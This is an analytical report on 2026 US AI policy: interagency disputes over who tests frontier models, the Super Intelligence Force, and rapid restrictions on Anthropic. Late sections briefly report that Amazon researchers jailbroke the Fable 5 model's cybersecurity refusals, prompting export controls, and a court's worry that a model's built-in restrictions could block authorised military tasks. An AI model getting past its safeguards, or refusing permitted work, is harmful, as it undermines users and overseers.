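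Bessent could summon bankers at short notice, but he could not, or would not, push an AI regulator through without the president. He has helped plan an independent body to vet AI models, similar to the industry-funded regulator that oversees American stockbrokers, but the plan was still being drafted in September, according to The Straits Times. Whether officials wait therefore seems to depend more on whether a measure needs Trump's consent than on how cautious they are.

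### Reluctance and its rivals

An official who does nothing may fear a reversal, but may also disagree with the measure, lack the power to take it, or believe that the choice belongs to the president. The reason should affect how the official behaves when the president's position changes.

An official who honestly disagrees with mandatory testing should keep that position whatever Trump says. Kratsios and Sacks have backed the industry's view that regulation risks stifling innovation, according to The Straits Times, and that view is enough to explain why they have not proposed mandatory testing. Fear would be a more likely explanation if an official had argued for testing in private, dropped it when Trump opposed it, and taken it up again when he changed his mind. Vance comes closest to the first half of this pattern. Unnamed sources told Bloomberg that he had floated using the Defense Production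 Act to compel companies to disclose information. Asked about the order on 19 May, he declined to discuss its details and said, "The president wants us to be pro-innovation." But officials seldom discuss an unsigned order in public, and his office did not respond to Bloomberg.

An official without legal authority could not act even after a clear signal. Frazier (2026) asks in the Lawfare article *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them* whether the National Cyber Director has the tools to handle the problem. The answer affects how to judge Cairncross, who holds the post. Sources told Axios that Bessent and his White House allies, who are Cairncross's rivals, think he has lacked urgency. Others describe him as a supporter of stronger safeguards, and he pitched a centre for evaluating new models within the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, according to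 Lawfare. He seems to have wanted to act but lacked the power to do so alone.

Deference is the hardest to separate from reluctance, because a good official is supposed to care what the elected president wants. Friedrich and Herman Finer, another political scientist, debated this in 1940 and 1941. Friedrich trusted officials to follow expert standards and public feeling. Finer thought they should answer to elected politicians and not decide for themselves what the public needed, so on his view an official who waits for Trump is doing the job properly.

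Even on Finer's account, though, an official has to tell the president what is at stake. A Commerce official can send the White House a memo about a dangerous model and defer to a refusal, but withholding the memo because Trump might dislike it makes the decision for him. After order 14409 ruled out licensing under its testing provisions, staff who did not design a licensing scheme were following a written instruction. Before June, without such an instruction, staff who did not raise licensing were more likely to be guessing what the president wanted.

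### What officials have said about their motives

There is little direct evidence that officials shelved measures because they feared Trump's reaction, and no official quoted in the coverage of these cases says so. The closest statement by a named person came from Dean Ball, who had already left the White House when he told the AP in May that administration officials "don't want to do it because it's politically risky in a million different ways". He may have meant the risk of angering voters, donors or companies as much as the president.

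An anonymous former official who had talked to the administration told CyberScoop that its early rhetoric against guardrails had caused a problem, because the administration now had no better word for what it wanted to do. This suggests that officials felt bound by what Trump's team had said before, but trouble explaining a policy need not have stopped anyone from drafting one.

The best evidence that officials fear punishment concerns talking to the press. Two former officials told AP about CAISI's new ties to the White House but stayed anonymous to protect current staff. People who expect to be punished for a former colleague's interview probably also expect to be punished for an unwelcome decision, though this does not necessarily follow.

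Measures that officials never proposed are even harder to trace than orders abandoned during clearance, which left drafts that Rudalevige could find in archives. Memos and emails could show whether an official wanted to act but held back. The Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold internal deliberations, so requests made now will probably yield little. Under the Presidential Records Act, the public can begin requesting White House records five years after a president leaves office, but the president can restrict access to confidential advice for up to twelve years. If Trump leaves in January 2029, requests can begin in January 2034 and the restrictions can last until January 2041.

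## Disputes between agencies over who leads

Bessent did not need anyone's consent to warn the heads of the largest banks about Mythos. But several offices had a claim to run a government-wide testing scheme, and in the spring of 2026 they argued for weeks over which should lead it. Some officials disagreed about how strict to be with AI companies, while others wanted nearly the same policy and disagreed mainly about who would be in charge.

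### Why departments defend their territory

In *Bureaucratic Politics* (1972), the political scientists Graham Allison and Morton Halperin treat a government decision as the outcome of bargaining among officials whose posts shape how they see the problem. A department needs money, staff and a mission that others recognise, so its leaders tend to prefer solutions that the department would carry out itself. Allison and Halperin call the regular procedure that determines who takes part in a decision, and at what stage, an "action channel". Because the channel determines who takes part, an official who changes it may change the decision without persuading anyone.

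Officials from different agencies can each claim the lead in good faith. Suppose the government wants to know whether a new model can break into computer networks. NSA staff break into networks themselves, so they will probably see the test as an intelligence task. Commerce officials will think of their relations with the companies, and Treasury officials will think of the banks. Each group may sincerely believe it is the right one to run the test, and each would gain influence if the president agreed.

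The theory has had critics from the start. Stephen Krasner argued in *Are Bureaucracies Important?* (1972) that a president chooses his department heads and decides which of them to listen to, so their quarrels last only as long as he lets them. Edward Rhodes tested the theory on the US Navy in *Do Bureaucratic Politics Matter?* (1994). If officials favour their own part of an organisation, the Navy should have spent more on aircraft when an aviator ran it and more on submarines when a submariner did. Rhodes found little sign of this in its budgets.

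The disputes over AI also give the theory mixed support. Offices competed for the lead much as Allison and Halperin would expect, but officials' posts were poor predictors of how much regulation they wanted.

### Overlapping mandates

Agencies can dispute who leads on a subject because Congress often gives several of them parts of the same problem, as the law professors Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi described in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (2012). Overlap brings in different kinds of expertise and lets one agency act when another can't. The Treasury's warning to the banks in April 2026 came when CISA had lost about a third of its staff. But agencies may also duplicate each other's work, give companies conflicting instructions, or each assume that the other is handling a task. Freeman and Rossi preferred coordinating agencies to merging them, using tools that include joint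 rules, signed agreements between agencies and White House supervision.

An agency that only has to consult another can ignore its advice, but if it needs the other agency's consent, that agency can veto the decision.

Six offices help design the testing framework under order 14409. Formally, the Treasury, the NSA and CISA must agree with one another but only have to consult the other three. They would still find it hard to ignore the National Cyber Director, because the order makes him their channel to the White House chief of staff.

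### The usual referee

Congress created the National Security Council in 1947 partly to settle such disputes. Working-level officials from every department with a stake meet first. Whatever they can't resolve goes up to the deputy heads, then to the Cabinet members, and finally to the president. The procedure can be slow, but each department hears the others' objections and has to answer them.

In May 2025 Trump removed his national security adviser, Michael Waltz, and gave the duties to Secretary of State Marco Rubio. Three weeks later the White House put more than 100 NSC staff on leave. Reuters reported that the aim was a staff of about 50, compared with more than 300 under Biden. Supporters of a small NSC argue that a large one starts to make policy itself and crowds out the departments. That argument is reasonable, but it depends on the departments being able to settle their disputes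 without much help.

By the summer of 2026, Wiles, the chief of staff, was settling many of the disputes over AI. In late July, WIRED reported that she was vetting proposals from all sides before they reached the Oval Office, and that Bessent, Lutnick and Cairncross were each taking their positions directly to her. Her decision was usually final. The report also described "little interagency coordination", and a senior White House official told the magazine that the debate over Chinese AI was "an argument with ten sides."

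One person can decide faster than a chain of committees, but Wiles is a political strategist who had seldom worked on AI policy before Mythos. If each Cabinet member sees her separately, nobody has to answer a rival's objections in person, and she has to spot the weak points in their arguments herself. She also could not stop an adviser with direct access to the president from going around her, as Sacks did in May. No source links the NSC cuts to a particular delay in AI policy, so the connection is plausible but unproven.

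### How the number of offices affects the time

A simple calculation shows why it matters how many offices have to agree. Suppose officials circulate a draft in rounds, and in each round every office accepts it with probability 0.8, independently of the others. With six offices, the chance that all accept in the same round is

0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26

If six offices must all approve a decision in the same round, and each independently has an 80 percent chance of approving, the chance that all six approve is 0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26. On average, they need about 3.8 rounds. With three offices, the chance rises to 0.8³ ≈ 0.51 and the average falls to about 2 rounds. If a round takes a week, the three extra offices add nearly two weeks, even though each is likely to approve in any given round.

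The calculation assumes that every office decides afresh each time, which is too pessimistic. An office that has accepted a draft will usually accept it again unless someone changes a part it cares about. The last column of the table shows the average if acceptance is permanent.

| Offices that must agree | Chance that all accept in one round | Average rounds if each decides afresh | Average rounds if acceptance is permanent |
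|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 51% | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 26% | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| 7 | 21% | 4.8 | 2.1 |

If acceptance is permanent, going from three offices to six adds less than half a round. Real clearance probably falls between the last two columns, because an edit that satisfies one department may reopen the question for another.

Objections aren't independent either. Two offices may object to the same sentence, so that one edit satisfies both, or they may want opposite things, such as a longer and a shorter testing period. In the calculation everyone eventually agrees, but two departments that both want to run the testing can circulate drafts indefinitely. This may be why some of the orders Rudalevige found in the archives were abandoned.

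A senior official can also overrule an objection, and drafters can leave offices out. TechCentral.ie's *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI* (2026) reports that a source told Politico the May order did not go through the interagency process. Other offices must have been involved, because officials were still arguing about the text the night before the signing, so the source probably meant that the drafters skipped the formal circulation to every department with a stake.

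From late April, ONCD held separate and joint meetings with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others, which commented on the draft's wording and indicated what they would not accept. ONCD's lawyer asked the industry representatives to sign non-disclosure agreements first. Some companies may therefore have known more about the draft than some departments did. Leaving departments out saves rounds of clearance, but it gives them more reason to object later.

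### The camps of May and June

Two senior White House officials described three camps to Politico in late May. Sacks wanted as little regulation as possible. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth and Emil Michael, one of his undersecretaries, wanted tighter restrictions on models like Mythos. Wiles and Bessent took a middle position, favouring a voluntary scheme that would give the government a first look. The Daily Beast's *Secret White House Rift Leaks After Trump's Sudden U-Turn* quotes one of the officials as saying Cairncross was "caught in the middle", trying both to please industry and to protect the government.

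This map shows how strict each camp wanted to be, but not the argument over who should do the testing. The table covers both. Its information on Commerce and on Cairncross's testing centre comes from The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*.

| Officials | What they reportedly wanted | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Sacks; Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council | A hands-off approach, to stay ahead of China | The Daily Beast, Axios |
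| Wiles and Bessent | Voluntary early access for the government | TechCentral.ie |
| Hegseth and Michael | Tighter limits on Mythos-type models, to keep them from rivals such as China | TechCentral.ie |
| Cairncross | A text that industry could accept; a large testing centre under the Director of National Intelligence | The Daily Beast, The Next Web |
| Commerce officials | Civilian testing, with intelligence agencies kept out of the lead | The Next Web |

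None of the people in the table spoke on the record, and the sources sometimes disagree. An official told Politico that Wiles was "a bit more hawkish than middle of the road". WIRED's *The Trump Administration Is at War With Itself Over AI Regulation* puts Cairncross in the same group as Wiles and Bessent rather than between the camps.

Michael's position is the hardest to determine. In May, officials cited by Politico counted him among the hawks, but a person familiar with the matter told WIRED that he was more interested in getting the Pentagon early access to new models and that the Pentagon had played a secondary role in the order. By October, *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) placed him with Sacks among those wary of rules that might slow development. He could hold all of these positions at once, since a Pentagon official might well want strict limits on what reaches China,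 first use of every new model and no rule that slows American laboratories. The Pentagon declined to comment to Politico, so his own account is missing.

When asked about the split, the White House told Politico that the president's team "is united in executing his bold agenda". This general statement of loyalty doesn't rule out disagreement over how the agenda should apply to AI.

### Who should test the models

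Commerce and the national security agencies both had a reasonable case for running the tests. *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*, a May Washington Post report by Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku, describes a sharp split over a plan to give intelligence agencies a bigger role, citing two people familiar with the matter. One person called it a "knife fight". Commerce had CAISI, its agreements with the developers and more than 40 evaluations. National security officials argued that a model able to find and exploit software flaws on its own was a matter for the intelligence agencies.

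According to The Next Web, Commerce officials replied that intelligence agencies would scare companies away from voluntary testing, and that other countries would see the tests as a weapon. The Next Web relied on other outlets' reporting and wrongly describes the May draft as containing reporting requirements, so its details may be unreliable. If it reports the argument correctly, the first claim looks doubtful, since companies had reportedly asked for the intelligence community to lead the reviews. The second is harder to dismiss, because an allied government might reasonably hesitate to rely on the NSA's verdict about an American product.

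Commerce's announcement of its new testing agreements disappeared from its website during this dispute. *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said CAISI staff were told to take the page down and given no explanation. The source did not say who gave the instruction, and neither the White House nor Commerce would explain the removal on the record.

Under the signed order, the NSA director decides which models count as covered frontier models, and Commerce only advises. But Commerce has kept much of the practical work. By October it was managing the voluntary reviews, which had covered leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to Curi's sources.

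Commerce lost control over publication, though. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that CAISI was told only to pause its public reports while the administration implemented the order. The pause was still in force in the autumn, months after the August deadline for the framework.

The disputes took time, but exactly how much is unknown. In mid-May, Axios attributed the stalled order to disagreement among officials and Trump's trip to Beijing. One industry source thought the administration might wait for the result of the summit. How long the order took also depends on the starting date. An official told Politico that the administration had known about Mythos since February, about two months before Anthropic announced it. Counted from February, the order took between 94 and 121 days to be signed.

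### Treasury and the National Cyber Director

The clash between Bessent and Cairncross over who should lead is the clearest example of a dispute between people who wanted similar things. Both had worked to revive the order in late May. By mid-June, sources told Axios that Cairncross believed the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross had not acted urgently enough. The dispute had deepened after that month's restrictions on Anthropic's models.

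Cairncross had a fair point about the division of labour. His office exists to coordinate cybersecurity policy, and CISA and NIST have usually led the work of reviewing serious software flaws and warning the people who need to fix them. But Order 14409 put the Treasury in charge of the clearinghouse for flaws. A technology industry source who had expected this told Axios in May, "It's not clear, just objectively speaking, why Treasury is involved".

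There are several possible reasons why the Treasury led, but none of the sources quotes an official giving one. Banks were an obvious target for hackers using a model like Mythos, and the Treasury is the lead agency for protecting the financial sector. Bessent had also acted first, in April, and had won Wiles's support. Another source told Axios that companies and infrastructure operators trust him as "a sober actor", which helps when a scheme depends on voluntary participation. CISA, the more natural choice, was short of staff.

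These reasons explain Bessent's involvement better than they justify having his department run the clearinghouse. The Treasury knows how banks work, but flaws in software used by hospitals and power companies are outside its usual business. In July, WIRED identified the department's point person on AI as Luke Pettit, the assistant secretary for financial institutions, who had come from a policy job in the Senate and worked with the department's chief information officer. The Treasury therefore has good links to banks but, as far as the reporting shows, little experience of deciding which flaws to patch first. The order reduces this problem by involving industry in the clearinghouse, though the Treasury still depends on others for technical judgement.

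In response to the Axios report, White House spokeswoman Liz Huston said that the president's team, "including Secretary Bessent and Sean Cairncross, is working closely together". ONCD did not respond to a request for comment. Huston named both men, so she was addressing the reported clash, but she didn't deny that Cairncross thought the Treasury was overstepping, which he could think while still working closely with Bessent.

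By September, Cairncross was on Bessent's side again and had joined him and Wiles in pressing for stronger oversight, according to The Daily Beast's *Major White House Split Leaks as Aides Freak Out*, which summarises the Wall Street Journal account that Hindustan Times reprinted. Sacks argued against them, with support from Zuckerberg and Huang.

The group still lost its largest proposal, the industry-funded regulator that Bessent had helped plan. Bloomberg had reported in July that the regulator would answer to the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to Scripps News' *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*. The Daily Beast reports that Trump decided against it on the advice of Musk, Zuckerberg and Huang. Ending the turf fight between Treasury and ONCD did not by itself produce a decision, since three senior officials agreed and still could not get the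 measure through.

### Commerce, the science office and Chinese models

By September, Commerce had a new rival in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, run by Kratsios. Curi (2026) reports in *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* that the two offices were "jockeying for influence" during a summit in North Carolina. Her evidence includes separate days for each office's speakers, an unplanned remark about data centres, and a dispute over whether better coordination would have brought Musk there in person. A source close to the administration's thinking described the science office as "thinkers" without Commerce's legal powers. A White House spokesperson called the story "fake news" and said the two offices were jointly leading a successful summit.

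Quarrels over seating and speakers show rivalry, but they don't show that it delayed a decision. The same article lists two decisions that were still open, one on the regulator that Bessent wanted and one on a replacement for Biden's rule on exporting advanced chips and models. Curi doesn't claim that the rivalry delayed either one, and Trump's own doubts are enough to explain the first delay.

Better examples of measures that never appeared come from 2025, when several offices proposed limits on Chinese AI. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), which relies on two sources close to the administration:

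- Commerce considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which would have cut off American access unless the government granted a licence.
- The NSA and ONCD considered a public warning about the threat from Chinese laboratories.
- The White House considered an order under which American companies could host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for a breach.
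- Commerce circulated draft rules that used its supply-chain powers against freely downloadable Chinese models.

Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation killed all four. The White House and Commerce did not respond to Axios.

Overlapping powers did not help here, since the proposals stalled on all four routes through at least three offices. This suggests that the obstacle was a policy disagreement, because a turf fight would more likely have left one office in charge of the measure. The proposals resurfaced in July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model and after Krishnan, one of the main sceptics, had left the White House. Even then, Cabinet members disagreed in public. Bessent threatened Chinese laboratories with sanctions, while Lutnick played down the new model's capabilities.

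### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump created the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 to bring the government's AI work together under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The other three leaders are Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, personnel chief Kupor and the Pentagon's Michael, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. Vance, Hegseth, Bessent and Wiles are members, and Sacks and former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice take part from outside, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. The force therefore includes someone from each of the camps that Politico described in May.

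The text of the Force's charter is known mainly through the Wall Street Journal, whose reporting other outlets repeat. The Force has 120 days, until 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. It will review how the government learns about hacks and other incidents, and recommend ways to strengthen the federal response under existing law. Officials told the Journal that the industry will remain mainly responsible for managing risk. Under the charter, members must also address threats without overregulation that could stifle innovation, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Trump can extend the work or move it to an agency.

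Four days before his appointment, Clayton told CNBC that he opposed a pause in developing more advanced models and that existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws could deal with AI's harms. He compared the task to aviation, where government promoted the industry and safety at the same time. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) shows him at his Senate confirmation hearing on 15 July, so he had led the intelligence agencies for less than three months.

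The post of director of national intelligence gives its holder practice at coordination. Congress created it in 2004 because the intelligence agencies had failed to share information before the September 2001 attacks. But many of those agencies belong to other departments, and the director's power over them is limited, especially over the ones inside the Pentagon. He has no ordinary authority over the Treasury or Commerce. None of the accounts of the charter mentions a power to overrule a department.

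Clayton's agency also has a stake in the outcome. In the spring, ONCD wanted to put the main testing centre under the Director of National Intelligence, and Commerce objected. If the Force now recommends moving its functions to an agency, Clayton's office will be an obvious candidate. So Commerce has reason to doubt his neutrality, even if he acts fairly.

### The Justice Department's own task force

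Nine days after Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, the Justice Department wrote a memo setting up its own Super Intelligence Task Force. It made the memo public on 5 November. The Associate Attorney General and an associate deputy attorney general lead the task force, whose members include staff from the FBI and the department's National Security Division. According to National Law Review, the task force organises criminal and civil cases involving AI, keeps investigations from conflicting, recommends priorities, deals with the Force and other agencies, takes over the work of an AI task force the department announced in January, and writes guidance for prosecutors.

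Parts of the new arrangement should save time. Two US attorneys' offices pursuing the same hackers would otherwise learn of each other's work late, and other agencies now have one place to call. The new group also takes over the January task force, so the department hasn't added a second body alongside it.

But prosecutors may also have a new step to take. The memo says that, when the group asks, they should notify it when they seek to open an investigation involving AI, and again before they seek charges or settle. The memo doesn't appear to require the group's approval. National Law Review's lawyers still expect the notice to slow investigations, and they note that the same Justice Department had removed approval requirements in certain other cases to avoid such delays. Defence lawyers also gain another office where they can raise objections. The effect will depend on how often the group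 asks and how broadly it defines a matter "involving AI". A broad definition could include any fraud in which someone used a chatbot to write the emails.

### One layer more or one fewer

In the clearance example, adding a seventh office that must agree raises the average number of rounds from 3.8 to 4.8. Giving a single body the final word would cut it to 1.3. The Force could act as a seventh office if the departments can appeal its conclusions, or as the final decision-maker if they can't.

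Bessent and Wiles currently see the president regularly, and Sacks stopped an order without holding a government post. No report describes Trump closing or merging ONCD, the NSC or any other office involved in AI policy. ONCD, the NSA and CISA jointly issued a statement on AI and cryptography on 2 December. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) describes an informal reporting line from CAISI to a White House office, which gives CAISI, one of the contested offices, two sets of superiors.

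The Force's one advantage over what came before is that it may prevent some late surprises, even without formal power, if it has people from all the camps argue in one meeting. Sacks stopped the May order when he spoke to Trump alone, but not the June one, when White House staff took part in the discussion. Kupor told Curi that the members would hold different views, as everyone in Washington does, and that he was "totally fine" with that.

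He also suggested that the Force might recommend dividing AI regulation among several agencies. That could be sensible, since bank and hospital regulators have different problems. But it would also keep the overlap that produced the disputes, and the departments would still need someone to settle them after February.

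## The quick restrictions on Anthropic in 2026

In 2026 the administration twice restricted an AI company within days, and both times it was Anthropic. In February Trump told federal agencies to stop using its Claude models, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. In June the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's two newest models, and the company took them offline worldwide.

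### The February instruction and the designation

The February dispute began over a contract. Federal contractors had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon wanted to add it to GenAI.mil, a military AI platform, on terms that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic accepted all lawful uses except mass surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon held that a supplier should not dictate how the armed forces use a tool they have bought.

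According to Mondaq's *Developments In Anthropic Challenges To Department Of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, Hegseth said at a meeting in late February that if Anthropic refused, he might either invoke the Defense Production Act and declare the company essential to national security or designate it a supply chain risk. A department that had already assessed the risk would probably not have offered these as alternatives, although a supplier can be both indispensable and unreliable.

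Anthropic kept its exceptions, and on 27 February Trump posted that agencies must "CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology". Hegseth posted that no military contractor could do business with the company. He also said Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months, which is hard to reconcile with an urgent threat.

After the posts, the Pentagon sent Anthropic two letters dated 3 March, each based on a different procurement statute. One cited 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which covers supply chain risk in the Pentagon's own purchasing, and the other cited 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. Mondaq's lawyers found, early in the litigation, that the government had issued no government-wide directions to carry out Trump's wider instruction.

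Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts and got opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the § 3252 designation on 26 March and ruled against the government on 27 August, six months after the posts. Lin accepted four of Anthropic's five claims, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026). She found that the Pentagon had retaliated against the company for publicly criticising the government, citing an internal Pentagon memo that gave Anthropic's dealings with the press as the reason for raising its risk level.

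Lin's ruling did not require the Pentagon to keep buying Claude. A government lawyer said the department planned to finish removing it by 30 September, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Wins Court Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting Over AI Safety*.

On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the § 4713 designation by two votes to one (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The majority accepted that Anthropic may have "noble intentions", but held that the statute concerns the company's actions, not its motives. Because Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, they thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would block tasks the military considers authorised.

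The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the government version of Claude after delivery, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The court still upheld the designation, finding it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. The same is true of most AI suppliers, so the ruling may give the Pentagon considerable power over other developers too. Anthropic had challenged the decision by 13 November, but while it stands the Pentagon can bar contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

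### How Amazon's warning led to the June controls

Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June, was the same underlying model as Mythos 5 with added safeguards that blocked many cybersecurity requests. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes thousands of hours of pre-launch testing by the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had approved the release, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Another source close to the company told Axios only that officials had known of the plan and not objected.

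Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way to get past a model's refusals. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon told Anthropic, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the jailbreak on 11 June during a White House call about something else. Officials suggested he tell Bessent, and he did the same day. He also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking ability of all the leading models, not only Anthropic's.

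This account comes from two anonymous sources familiar with Amazon, and the company would not confirm it. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had a strong financial reason not to provoke a shutdown. At least five other companies, which the sources did not name, called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

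The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic got on Friday 12 June. An administration official told Axios that colleagues had spent hours early that day trying to persuade the company to withdraw Fable. An Anthropic source described a 1 p.m. call that gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and no details of the threat. According to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, officials told Politico that they had tried to persuade the company for around 24 hours. That probably includes the officials' own deliberations, because about a day passed between Jassy's warning and the formal letter.

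Officials had security researchers test Amazon's claim before acting, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Nairametrics' *Amazon CEO’s complaint triggered block on Anthropic AI models* (2026). A senior official told the newspaper that Trump approved the action, although some in the White House feared it would hinder innovation. Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m., and users lost access by about 10 p.m.

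Lutnick required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could have access to the models in any country. The requirement did not apply to Americans, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality on short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

### The legal basis of the letter

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends privately to tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department has used such letters fairly regularly for semiconductor exports to China, according to Just Security. But it had never been known to use export controls against a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

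Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter rested on two provisions. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A Commerce regulation allows the department to require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia will get the item.

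Both provisions fit the restrictions awkwardly. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulation concerns a defined list of countries, while Lutnick's letter covered foreigners from all countries. The harder question is whether using a model counts as exporting it. A user abroad sends a question and gets an answer, but never receives the model's parameters. The Commerce Department had explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not by itself count as a release.

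Commerce could reply that foreign laboratories can copy some of a model's abilities by training their own model on its answers, as Anthropic has warned. The essay argues that the export rules already allow a similar risk. Engineers can laboriously work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet giving the finished program to a foreign national in the United States does not count as an export.

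Legion Legaltech, a company outside the dispute, sued over the directive on 23 June. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, so the courts may never rule on the directive.

### How the June controls ended

More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter on 14 June asking the government to lift the restrictions, and Anthropic's technical staff met officials at Commerce the next day. On 26 June Lutnick let selected "trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5. He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) records that access returned on 1 July.

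In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in its models, work with the government on standards for future releases, and report malicious activity. According to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the jailbreak in more than 99% of cases, and CAISI tested the safeguards and called them "extraordinarily strong". Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its commitments.

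### The intervals compared

| Decision | Counted from | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Order 14409, signed 2 June | Mythos announcement in April | 33 to 62 days |
| Order 14409, signed 2 June | Cancelled signing on 21 May | 12 days |
| Supply chain designation, letters dated 3 March | Posts of 27 February | 4 days |
| Export controls, 12 June | Jassy's warning to Bessent | 1 day |
| Export controls, 12 June | Release of Fable | 3 days |
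| Export controls, 12 June | Mythos announcement in April | 43 to 72 days |
| Withdrawal of the export controls, 30 June | Lutnick's letter | 18 days |
| Preliminary injunction against the designation | Posts of 27 February | 27 days |
| California ruling against the designation | Posts of 27 February | 181 days |
| Appeals court ruling for the designation | Posts of 27 February | 210 days |

The June controls look about as slow as the order if both are counted from the Mythos announcement, though that is a harsh count because nobody could restrict Fable before it existed. But the one-day count may understate how long the decision took. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable's release, after Anthropic added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the administration had approved for access to Mythos. One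 was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said that it had quickly cut off a telecoms company when asked. If the Post is right, the idea already existed inside the government, and Amazon's warning got it adopted.

The rows on the withdrawal and the court rulings show that some of the time saved at the start was lost later. Companies can usually argue about a general rule before it takes effect, but Anthropic had to argue about its restrictions afterwards, and in the February case it was still doing so 259 days later.

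### Why these decisions were quick

Lutnick and Hegseth used powers that Congress had already given their departments, whereas the drafters of order 14409 needed several departments to agree. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the June letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but they don't have to approve a letter that imposes a licence requirement. Bessent and Cairncross, who were already at odds over who should lead, both joined the talks with Anthropic, but only Lutnick had to sign the letter.

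Dealing with one firm also let officials avoid the hardest part of writing a rule, deciding whom it covers. Anthropic said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws Amazon's researchers had found. Lutnick only had to name two products, whereas a general rule would have restricted both Fable and GPT-5.5 unless it included a test that covered Fable but not GPT-5.5. Order 14409 gave agencies 60 days to design such a test.

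Still, legal power and a single target were not enough. Commerce had both in 2025, when it considered putting Chinese laboratories on its Entity List but did not act. By July 2026 the list had gone without a new entry since the previous October, a pause that the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, calls the longest since 2008. In June, Lutnick also had the president's approval and a target whose leaders Trump had already insulted in public.

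Two cases involving the same company can't show which of these conditions mattered most. A quick restriction on a developer that Trump likes would be a better test.

### The administration's case for acting quickly

Officials had a reasonable argument for acting quickly in June. If Fable's safeguards failed, anyone with an account might have had the abilities that Anthropic had thought too dangerous to release. Waiting for a rule would have left the model available in the meantime.

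Sacks wrote on X that officials had acted "reluctantly" after Amodei "refused" to "fix the jail break or de-deploy the model", according to The Standard's *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US crackdown, source says*. He hoped that Anthropic would fix the problem and put Fable back on sale, which is roughly what happened. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), an angrier administration official said that Anthropic had known a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway.

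Anthropic had said at the launch that no developer could prevent every jailbreak. It called Amazon's method narrow, saying it revealed a few minor flaws that were already known. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security firm Luta Security, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions that ordinary defenders ask. She is an independent expert, but she read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request. According to Spencer Fane, however, the researchers also produced code showing how to exploit the flaws.

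The new filter is some evidence that Fable's safeguards could have been better and that government pressure improved them. It does not show that a shutdown was necessary, because Anthropic might have built the same filter with Fable still online.

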